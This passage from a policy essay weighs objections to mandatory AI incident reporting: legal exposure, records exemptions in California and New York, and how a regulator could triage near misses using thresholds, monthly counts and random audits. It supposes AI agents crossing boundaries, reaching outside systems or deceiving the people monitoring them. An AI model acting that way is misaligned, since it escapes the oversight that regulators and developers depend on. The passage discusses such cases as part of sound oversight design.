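Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate, and Hoefer points out that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer the shortest report the law allows. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

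Such protection has to be narrow. If reporting the breach excused OpenAI from paying for the damage, Hugging Face would have to cover its own losses. A fairer rule would prevent courts from using a company's report as evidence against it, while still letting victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The company should lose the protection if it conceals something or fails to carry out its repair plan. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots similarly excludes accidents and crimes from its protection.

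California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This lets companies report candidly with less risk, but it also makes it harder for other developers and the public to learn from incidents, because they will get only anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Because the reporting laws cover so few companies, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to avoid identifying anyone.

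The last objection is that regulators could receive more reports than they can read, as Google did before it stopped accepting some bug reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. Near misses would make triage much harder. Suppose developers run two million agent tests a month, and an agent harmlessly crosses a boundary in one of every 1,000, producing 2,000 near misses. If each takes five hours to assess, the regulator needs 10,000 hours a month, or more than 60 full-time staff.

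*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses combining thresholds for mandatory reporting with voluntary channels. A regulator could require a full report only when an agent reaches a system outside the company or deceives the people monitoring it. If that happened in 1% of the near misses, the regulator would receive 20 full reports a month, which one person could assess in 100 hours. For the other near misses, developers would send monthly counts by cause.

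A serious fault can be counted under a harmless heading. To guard against this, the regulator could choose 50 of the remaining near misses at random each month and ask for the full records. Reading them would take another 250 hours, so the office would need two or three people instead of more than 60. Developers wouldn't know in advance which near misses the regulator would read.
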